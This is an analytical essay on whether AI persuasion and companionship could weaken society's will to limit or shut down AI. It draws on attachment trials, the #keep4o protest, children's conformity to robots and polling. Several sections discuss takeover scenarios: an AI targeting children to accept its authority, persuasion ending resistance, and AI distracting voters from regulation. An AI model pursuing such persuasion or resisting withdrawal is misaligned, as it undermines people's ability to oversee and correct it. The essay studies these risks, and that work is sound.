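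Users can become attached to an AI that has no feelings, as long as they perceive a relationship with it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

Kirk and colleagues warn that such relationships may compromise people's ability to control AI systems. This could happen if an AI shapes someone's idea of good advice so that its bad advice looks fine to them. However, friends and spouses also shape each other's standards, and most people would not call that a loss of control. The argument also depends on AI having this effect, and the 2025 paper did not provide evidence that it does.

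### What a month of conversation changes

Several of the same researchers then tested part of the idea in the trial that began with the British survey. Participants talked to an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. They assigned participants to versions at random, and also assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

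At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. When the trial finished, 44 percent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

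Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, which they classified as showing signs of dependence. The warm versions caused only a small part of this. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters. The warm versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

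Reliance on the AI included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. After a week, it was 7 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics, and after four weeks it was 10 points higher. This supports the early part of the mechanism, in which people bring more of their lives to an AI as they keep using it.

People in the trial who used warm versions also moved about 5 points towards thinking that AI systems really are conscious, though most participants still doubted it. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The researchers noted that these beliefs could influence debates about AI rights, but did not report whether participants supported such rights. People who come to think that an AI can suffer may object to shutting it down even if their values have not changed.

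Everyone in these comparisons talked to an AI, so the results don't show how a month with AI differs from a month without it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also had no group without a chatbot. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Average emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up more dependent and lonelier, and those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led to longer use.

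In the randomized part of that study, people who used an expressive voice version of the chatbot were slightly less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. However, voice users averaged about six minutes a day and typists about four, and comparing people with equal times leaves out any dependence caused by the extra use. Personal conversations also led to slightly less dependence than conversations on topics people chose themselves. In the British trial, personal conversations increased reliance compared with conversations about politics. It is therefore unclear whether intimate conversation in itself makes people dependent.

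The five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that people who actively used chatbots for social and emotional purposes became more attached than a comparison group. They did not report a significant rise in dependence overall, but the heaviest users had more trouble with withdrawal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that the researchers had encouraged these 89 active users to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day.

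People who are more attached to an AI may also trust its advice more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes companion users who came to treat their companions' judgments and advice as reliable. In a survey summarized in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people who were more attached to AI reported greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. An unclear sense of self might make someone's values easier to shift. However, a survey taken at one time cannot show whether attachment makes people's sense of self less clear or whether an unclear sense of self draws some people to AI companions.

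### How often people hand over their judgment

Trials like these measure people's feelings towards an AI better than they measure what people let it decide. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for the decisions people left to the AI. Few people outside Claude's developer, Anthropic, could get access to this data, and two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

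The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, the three dangers in the researchers' forest example.

The ratings mostly measure whether a conversation could have such an effect, not whether it did.

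| What could be distorted | What counted as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

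Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8 percent of them were rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. At the rate found, about 76,000 of every 100 million conversations a day would be rated severe for distortion of beliefs.

Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the AI that rated the conversations. If it wrongly labelled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, compared with the roughly 1,140 severe cases reported for beliefs. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale had only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated as "severe" would still count as within one level. The researchers accept that their figures are not precise.

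In the same study, about one conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment to the AI. Some users kept files recording their shared history with an AI partner, including anniversaries. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence. One user asked, "should I shower or eat first". Possible distortion was more common in such conversations. Signs of actual distortion were also more common, especially where users were attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. We would expect this pattern if the slow mechanism were at work, but a personal crisis could also cause both the attachment and the bad decisions.

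The AI rarely pushed users to defer to it. They asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude went along with it. Such deference is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues compare it to children following their parents' guidance, and point out that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. They consider deference harmful when people end up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their values.

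In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own. Some of this drop is to be expected, because regret was one of the signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, so training on such ratings could reward the AI for encouraging false beliefs.

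The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about them may also have become rarer, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

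The researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow a person from one to the next, so their findings don't show whether anyone's judgment weakened over months. They also had no comparison with people who take the same questions to friends, priests or astrologers. To find out whether reliance on AI reduces the will to resist it, researchers would need to survey the same users repeatedly about limits on AI.

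### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

One group of users tried to stop a company from withdrawing an AI system they were attached to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which was known for its warmth and tendency to flatter. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

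The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite a second, larger wave of protest. OpenAI said it had used the earlier feedback to improve the personality of newer models, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal to those who could still use it, because only paying users had access and most ChatGPT users did not pay. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

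Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag that 6,270 accounts made on X from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages. This count leaves out replies, deleted posts and people who protested elsewhere, but it suggests a campaign of thousands. By comparison, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users would be about 800,000 people.

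An AI model sorted the posts by what they called for. Of the 27,560 posts that made a clear demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained, and about 20 percent for users to have more control over which model they used. Twelve percent made broader claims about rights and welfare, but this category covered the rights of people as well as AI, so it doesn't show how many posts called for rights for GPT-4o. Wu had not yet checked how reliably the AI sorted the demands.

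In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) had two people read all 1,482 English posts collected from the first nine days, from 381 accounts. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 percent versus 15 percent), but were not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that being forced to switch angered people for reasons beyond the loss of a companion.

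*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes attachment a safety concern. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. On that view, users had willingly delayed the correction of a flawed system.

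But fighting for a product is different from accepting AI control. The protesters wanted a company to answer to its users, which is a demand for more human control over AI, though by different humans. They objected to a newer AI as well as defending an older one, and their demands were compatible with strict laws on AI in general. Many would probably have said they wanted such laws, but neither study measured this. Nor can either study show whether the protesters would have defended GPT-4o if they had believed it was dangerous.

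It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. People who already valued friendship may simply have come to see GPT-4o as a friend. Some might have refused to use it if they had known how attached they would become, while others would have welcomed the attachment.

The campaign still shows that attachment can make an AI system harder to withdraw, even when its users are a small minority and its developer wants it gone. In Barnes's scenario, the developer instead encourages the attachment to keep regulators away. A government trying to shut down a popular companion could then face opposition from both the company and millions of its users.

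## Children raised with AI companions

Everyone old enough to vote in 2026 spent their early childhood without chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. An AI would have to change or bypass these people's existing views to get them to accept its authority. Children who grow up with AI companions might accept that authority from the start, without needing to be persuaded.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that adults are difficult to convert because the ideas they already hold are hard to replace. Religions have therefore grown mainly by other means, such as high birth rates and conquest. The post suggests that an AI could target children, as religions have done, if adults prove too difficult to manipulate.

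One weakness of the comparison is that believers raise their own children, while an AI would have to reach other people's, and parents and schools can refuse. Barnes expected that people who feared manipulation would try to limit their children to material that matched the family's ideology. Some parents might then choose a companion that teaches children to distrust AI, which would also lock in a set of values but would preserve the will to resist.

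### How a majority can disappear

Suppose 70 percent of voters want strict limits on AI, but only 30 percent of people who grow up with it do. Each year one sixtieth of the electorate dies, and people raised with AI replace them. After 30 years, support for strict limits falls to 50 percent, although no voter has changed their mind.

This route is slow, so it matters only if people keep their power over AI for decades. It also fits the definition of value corruption poorly. A four-year-old who has never wondered who should run a hospital has no view to lose, and could not have rejected the process beforehand. Her parents might have objected, but the definition depends on what she herself would have thought. A whole generation could therefore accept AI control without any value corruption. A clearer case is a twelve-year-old who likes making her own decisions but stops caring about doing so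 after years with a companion.

Christiano distinguished ordinary drift in values, some of which he endorsed, from changes found by a computer search. The distinction also applies to upbringing. Parents and teachers have limited skill at passing on their values, they contradict one another, and children argue back. A company that tests thousands of versions of a companion and keeps the ones children return to is running a search, even if it wants only longer conversations. Drift that nobody steers could also favour AI, because a misaligned system can copy its aims unchanged for a century, whereas people have to teach their values to each new generation.

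### How many children use AI

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Sixty-eight percent had asked AI for advice, and 33 percent had used it as a companion. But about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of Australians with AI friends gave the relationship a high rating, compared with 12 percent of Poles.

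Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. It could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

The best figures for younger children come from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports its survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Thirty-six percent of 9-year-olds, 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. If the sample was spread evenly by age, it included about 135 children of each age, so the figure for 9-year-olds could be off by about eight points either way. Children who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour with it, whatever their age.

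The question combined chatbots and companions, so it does not show how many children treat an AI as a friend. An earlier Common Sense Media survey asked 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 specifically about companions. Digital Journal reports that 72 percent had used one at least once, which is very different from growing up with one. It also reports that a third of users had chosen to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person.

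Many young people bring their troubles to chatbots. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports that most children say they use chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, and 51 percent found it easy to talk to one about such things. Far fewer (37 percent) found it easy to talk to psychologists, but more found it easy to talk to friends (68 percent) or parents (61 percent), so chatbots had not displaced the people closest to them.

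Gallup's participants were between about 11 and 18 when ChatGPT appeared, so none of them had such a chatbot in early childhood. The 9-year-olds in the American survey were about five at the time, which makes them one of the first groups whose upbringing could be used to test the argument.

### Whether children trust machines more than adults do

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but several actors spoke first and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, people went along with the actors 32 percent of the time.

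In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the test with three 58-centimetre-tall robots in place of the actors. Each participant judged 18 sets of lines, and the robots answered wrongly on 12 of them.

Of the 60 adults, a third did the test alone, a third with human actors and a third with robots. The human actors made adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, 21 of them alone and 22 with robots. The children with robots did worse only when the robots were wrong, so the excitement of being with robots does not explain the result. On those trials, 74 percent of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched about half the time, because there were two wrong lines to choose from.

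The children answered aloud, so some may have repeated an answer they did not believe. The researchers did not test children alongside other children, so it is unclear whether three classmates would have influenced them more than the robots did. Vollmer and colleagues also considered that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. This matters for companions because a parent or school often supplies the device, and a child may take that as a sign that its advice is sound.

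Later research found exceptions to the contrast in the paper's title. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) called the 2018 findings incomplete and reported that a social robot can make adults conform too. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) reviewed the field in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* and concluded that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies but not all.

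Older children can be harder to fool than adults. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* reports an experiment in which 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a person or a robot. The partner gave several correct answers, then several wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, and they became more sceptical after it made mistakes.

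Very young children also notice who is reliable. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot naming objects. The children preferred to learn a new word from whichever had named familiar objects correctly, and leaned towards the robot if both had been correct. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, researchers in Singapore found that younger children accepted new information from an inaccurate human more readily than from an inaccurate robot. Children may therefore forgive a machine's mistakes less easily, but they would notice few mistakes in a companion that is nearly always right about things they can check.

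People follow others because they want to fit in or because they think the others know better, and these experiments do not always separate the two reasons. Research that González-Oliveras and colleagues review found that people felt more pressure to fit in with humans than with machines, but took information about equally from computers, robots and other people. A chatbot that answers questions in private influences people mostly by seeming to know better, so we may learn little about its influence from the difference between children and adults in the line test.

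González-Oliveras and colleagues tested this second kind of influence on 22 secondary school students. Each worked on a geometry problem with a robot and produced evidence for the correct solution. The robot then argued for a wrong one. Three students agreed at once, 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for larger studies, that frequent chatbot users may resist less. They tested no adults and no human persuaders, so the experiment does not show that teenagers are easier to mislead than adults or that robots are better at misleading them than people are.

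Trust may become more selective during the teenage years. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while those aged 14 to 18 trusted theirs more conditionally. The two groups worked in different settings, which could also explain the difference. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu and Wang (2025) found that Chinese middle-school students generally reported fairly high trust in chatbots and overestimated how much they knew about AI. The more psychologically resilient students trusted chatbots more.

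Children's reports may also differ from their behavior. In the imitation game described in *Who will you imitate?*, children said they had copied a robot's odd movements more than the video showed. The researchers suspected that the children were giving the answer they thought was right.

These studies are about lines, words, geometry and movements. A child can believe everything a robot teaches her about triangles and still think people should be able to switch it off. To test the generational claim, researchers would have to ask children directly whether people should be able to switch robots off, and ask them again years later.

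### Whether young people want AI in charge

Young adults are more hopeful than older people about romantic AI companions. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six major economies. Almost half of young adults thought these companions would make people happier over the next decade by giving emotional support. The share fell steadily with age, to a quarter of those aged 55 and over.

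The generational claim predicts this pattern, but the question was about happiness. Someone can welcome AI romance and still want strict laws on AI, and many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o may have held both views.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) came closer to asking about AI's authority. In its survey of about 1,058 people across 70 countries, 38 percent trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. That figure combines all ages, and it may reflect a low opinion of politicians as much as a high opinion of AI. It would be more useful here to ask whether people should be able to overrule an AI that usually decides well, and to compare the answers of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

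Heavy use of AI does not reliably lead people to approve of it. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* covers nearly 2,850 adolescents.

| Country | Use chatbots daily | Say AI has a positive impact on young people |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 46% | 68% |
| United States | 36% | 43% |
| France | 20% | 39% |

American teenagers were almost twice as likely as French ones to use chatbots every day, but only four percentage points more likely to see AI's impact as positive. Brazilians were far more positive than Americans, although the difference in daily use was smaller. National attitudes may therefore affect teenagers' views of AI more than how much they use it.

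Young people show other signs of wariness about AI. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 11 percent of teenage users and 15 percent of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed AI "a lot". No other screen medium in the survey had so wide a gap between use and enjoyment. When asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4 percent of young people chose ChatGPT, while 32 percent of teenagers and 66 percent of younger children chose YouTube. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may see AI as a tool they don't expect to love, or that teenagers have mixed feelings about using it. Gault adds that nearly half of the young people Gallup surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI at most a few times in the past month. In 2026, a crowd booed a graduation speaker for praising AI, which also suggests that familiarity has not made every student fond of it.

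Each of these results describes a single moment, so they can't show whether this wariness is growing. To detect a trend, researchers would have to ask people of the same ages the same questions in different years. Growing wariness would count against the generational claim, which predicts that familiarity will bring acceptance.

### Separating age, birth year and events

Even repeated surveys could mislead. Young people might trust AI more because they are young, because they were born into a world that had it, or because of something happening at the time. Researchers call these age, cohort and period effects. Suppose two surveys, 20 years apart, find these invented levels of trust on a 100-point scale:

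| Year of survey | People aged 20 | People aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 50 |
| 2046 | 60 | 50 |

One explanation is that people in every generation lose 10 points of trust in AI between the ages of 20 and 40. Another is that people born 20 years later trust AI 10 points more throughout their lives, but events between 2026 and 2046 lower everyone's trust by 10 points. Both explanations fit all four numbers, but growing up with AI makes a lasting difference under the second and none under the first. Surveying more ages in more years cannot by itself separate steady trends like these, because a person's age and the year of the survey determine their year of birth.

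Researchers can learn more by comparing children of the same age, in the same year, who have had different amounts of contact with AI. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because lonely children may be more likely to seek out a companion. A better study would randomly encourage some families to wait a few years before giving their children one, then ask the children in both groups, once they are adults, whether people should be able to shut AI systems down. The study would have to start soon. In the American survey, 64 percent of 9-year-olds had never used an AI chatbot or companion, compared with 27 percent of 13-year-olds.

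It would also take a long time. A child who was five when ChatGPT appeared will turn 18 in about 2035, so no dataset can yet cover children raised with such chatbots into adulthood. Today's surveys of young adults cannot confirm the generational claim either, because a 20-year-old who is hopeful about AI in 2026 did not spend early childhood with an AI companion.

### Rules on companions for minors

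The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but many younger children use them, which suggests that the limit does little. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with these characters. Any such age limit works only if the company can find out how old its users are.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to an AI. In a long conversation, it must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. A 10-year-old who claims to be an adult may get none of these protections, because the duties depend on what the operator knows.

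Reminders may also do little to prevent attachment or influence, judging by Weizenbaum's secretary and the British experiment with labelled chatbots. California's rules for minors do not restrict what a companion may teach children about AI. An operator could send every reminder on time while its companion tells children that machines make fairer decisions than people.

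## From changed individuals to a society that does not resist

If an AI changed the values of a million people scattered across a country of 300 million, the other 299 million could still vote for limits or shut the system down. The argument's fifth premise is that AI can change the values of enough people, or the right ones, to stop a whole society from resisting. How many people that takes depends on who can stop the AI and how long they have to act.

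### When it becomes too late

Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, may come years before any AI takes power. "AI takeover" usually suggests AI systems commanding armies and giving people orders, and anyone who plans around the date when that happens may act too late. The philosopher Toby Ord had made the same point about catastrophes such as climate change, whose effects arrive long after the last chance to prevent them.

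In one of Kokotajlo's examples, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and politics has become so tribal that no warning about AI gets through to governments or AI projects. The people who would warn them may have fallen out with one another, or become worse at working out what is true. Nobody in this example has come to want AI control, but most people are absorbed in other fights, and those who still want limits can't get governments or AI projects to listen. Persuasion could therefore end effective resistance without changing what anyone thinks about AI.

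A critic objected that no such date exists in the world itself, because the date depends on what people can do. The critic gave the example of a one-kilogram ball in free fall. After t seconds its momentum is 9.8 × t, so a net that can stop a momentum of 19.6 is too weak after two seconds, while a net twice as strong works for four. The critic also expected people to lose influence over AI gradually, with no single moment when everything went wrong.

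Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point relative to a particular group and its current influence. He also acknowledged in his post that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. Another commenter suggested that influence could grow as well as shrink, because people who don't see a problem today may understand it much better later.

The critic is right, and the correction makes the idea more useful. Different ways of stopping AI have different deadlines. It may become too late to campaign for new laws while a president can still order a shutdown, and too late for that order to work while engineers can still cut the power.

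### Who would have to stop resisting

Voters, officials and the staff of AI developers each hold some of the power to stop an AI. If any one of these groups could stop it alone, the AI would be safe from them only once all three had lost the will to resist. If stopping it takes all three, the AI would be safe once any one of them had lost that will. Suppose each group has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its will to resist. The chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, but the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If all three take advice from the same AI, their chances are not independent, and 99.2 percent is too high.

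The real situation is somewhere between these cases. A developer can switch off its own model without asking voters, but it can't switch off a rival's. A government with the legal power to do so can stop every developer in its country.

In the United States, giving the government that power usually takes a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. Forty-one senators can therefore block new limits that most voters want, which helps opponents of limits as long as none exist. Once limits become law, the same obstacles protect them from repeal, so it should be easier to keep a country from adopting limits than to persuade it to repeal them.

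Developers' staff are an even smaller group, and they can refuse to run a system or warn the public about it. That power shrinks as AI takes over their work and fewer of them are left to refuse. Their leaders still say they want human control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to keep people in control of the future. Such a statement is weak evidence of what they would do if a shutdown threatened their company.

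### A vote on limiting AI

Suppose 55 percent of voters want a strict limit on AI. Half of them talk with an AI that argues against it, and 48 percent of those who talk change sides, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British policy. Support for the limit then falls by 55 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 13.2 points, to 41.8 percent.

This is close to an upper bound for a single round of conversations. The people in those experiments gave their new answers right after hearing one side, and some people change their answers on a second survey even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Half of supporters is also a lot of people to have the conversation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which only 10 percent of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to decide who to vote for. If a tenth of the limit's supporters had the conversation,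 support would fall by 2.6 points and the limit would keep its majority.

The effect also fades. In earlier studies, about 40 percent of the change in political opinions remained after a month, and 14 percent after five to ten months. If the same shares of converts keep their new opinion, support for the limit would be 49.7 percent after a month and 53.2 percent after five to ten months.

Suppose an equally persuasive AI argues for the limit with half of the 45 percent who oppose it. This adds 45 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 10.8 points, which brings support back up to 52.6 percent.

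| What happens | Support for the limit |
|---|---|
| Before any conversations | 55.0% |
| One AI argues against it, vote held at once | 41.8% |
| Same, vote held a month later | 49.7% |
| Same, vote held five to ten months later | 53.2% |
| An equal AI argues for it, vote held at once | 52.6% |
| The AI in favour reaches only a quarter of opponents, vote held at once | 47.2% |

When two equally persuasive AI systems have equal access to people, the majority shrinks because the larger side has more people to lose. In this model, further rounds bring its support closer to 50 percent but never below it. Unequal access can reverse the result even if both systems argue equally well, so it matters who controls the assistants that people already use.

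The outcome also depends on how soon the vote follows the conversations. If an unopposed AI talked to supporters of the limit just before the vote, it would need to reach only about one in five of them to end the majority. If it talked to every supporter once, five to ten months before the vote, the limit would still have about 51 percent support.

Censorship could help a persuader by suppressing opposing views. A commenter on Barnes's 2021 analysis imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubling the effect of propaganda, without any chatbots. The commenter compared populations to territory that ideologies fight over, and expected the ideologies with the newest tools to spread and become more dogmatic. The voting example leaves out both censorship and conversations between people, in which converts might persuade their friends or be persuaded back.

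### Whether AI would still need force

The number of people who must stop resisting also depends on whether AI eventually controls military force. In the discussion of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the post's wording misled readers into picturing a future without robot armies. The news site Vox had described one of the post's scenarios as a world where people become irrelevant and serve machines they created. Shulman thought AI systems in such scenarios would eventually control or create armed forces that even a united humanity could not defeat.

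Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence". But he expected people to lose before AI could beat a united humanity, because an AI has easier ways to win than a clean war. He also worried that talk of robot armies would make unity look like a solution when it would only delay the problem. He thought the chance to prevent disaster would be gone long before such armies were killing people, and guessed that the gap might be about a year. Shulman agreed that AI could win by other means, but thought people would understand the danger better if writers were clear about where it leads.

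Another commenter asked why armies mattered at all, and could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion, with the physical elimination of humans as an afterthought. In this scenario, everyone might agree to euthanasia, perhaps without understanding what they had agreed to. If there was violence, most of it might be between humans. Kokotajlo has described a similar case, in which people do the fighting, research and financial management for an AI that has persuaded them to serve its goals.

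On these two views, persuasion has to achieve very different things. If AI will have overwhelming force within a few years, it only has to delay resistance until then, and false reassurance or a few dozen doubtful senators might be enough. Without force of its own, an AI would need human followers to defend it, or would have to keep people from wanting their power back for as long as it ruled. Shulman's version is easier to believe because it needs less persuasion, but it also makes changed values less important, since what people want no longer matters once AI has overwhelming force.

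### How institutions could stop defending people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route that requires neither an army nor a plan by any AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to miss because every known society has depended on human work and thought.

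Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that treats too many people badly risks a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the military, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. If AI supplied most of the revenue and did most of the policing, many more governments could be in that position. They might also use AI to predict protests and stop them early.

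Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some harm the people who hold them, but a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful belief can survive without thriving human believers.

An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Even models from other companies would take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

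AI could also speed up this competition between ideas. Societies have taken decades to become wary of spam, online radicalization and addictive feeds, and may have much less time to learn to resist whatever AI produces.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on government to protect people from a bad economy, or on voters to protect them from a bad government, can move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their jobs to AI, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. The government then no longer needs revenue from its citizens, who depend on it for their living. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Anyone who refuses to go along with this loses out to less reluctant competitors.

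In this account, people may want to resist all along but lose their leverage. It therefore explains how a majority could lose influence better than how its values could change. Those values might also change, because people would get much of their news, advice and company from AI.

The account is theoretical, and the comparison with oil states supports only part of it. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. No government has ever been able to do without people altogether, so there is no historical evidence of how a government would treat them if it could.

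### What Americans want in 2026

Support for limits on AI has been rising in the United States as AI spreads. If everyday use were already wearing down people's will to resist AI, that support should be falling. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60 percent in December 2025. Only 12 percent wanted less. If each survey questioned about 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

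Frequent users were much more hopeful about AI than other people. Use may soften people's views a little, or hopeful people may use AI more. But 62 percent of frequent users still wanted more regulation, as did 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology and majorities of every generation.

Other polls had similar results. Labow reports that in the September survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

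The will to resist requires a readiness to act as well as a wish for limits, and that readiness is harder to judge. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 to 21 percent in the same ten months, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI was the main reason for only 1 percent of votes in the November midterm elections. An AI or a company that opposed limits might therefore encourage people to care more about other issues instead of trying to change their values.

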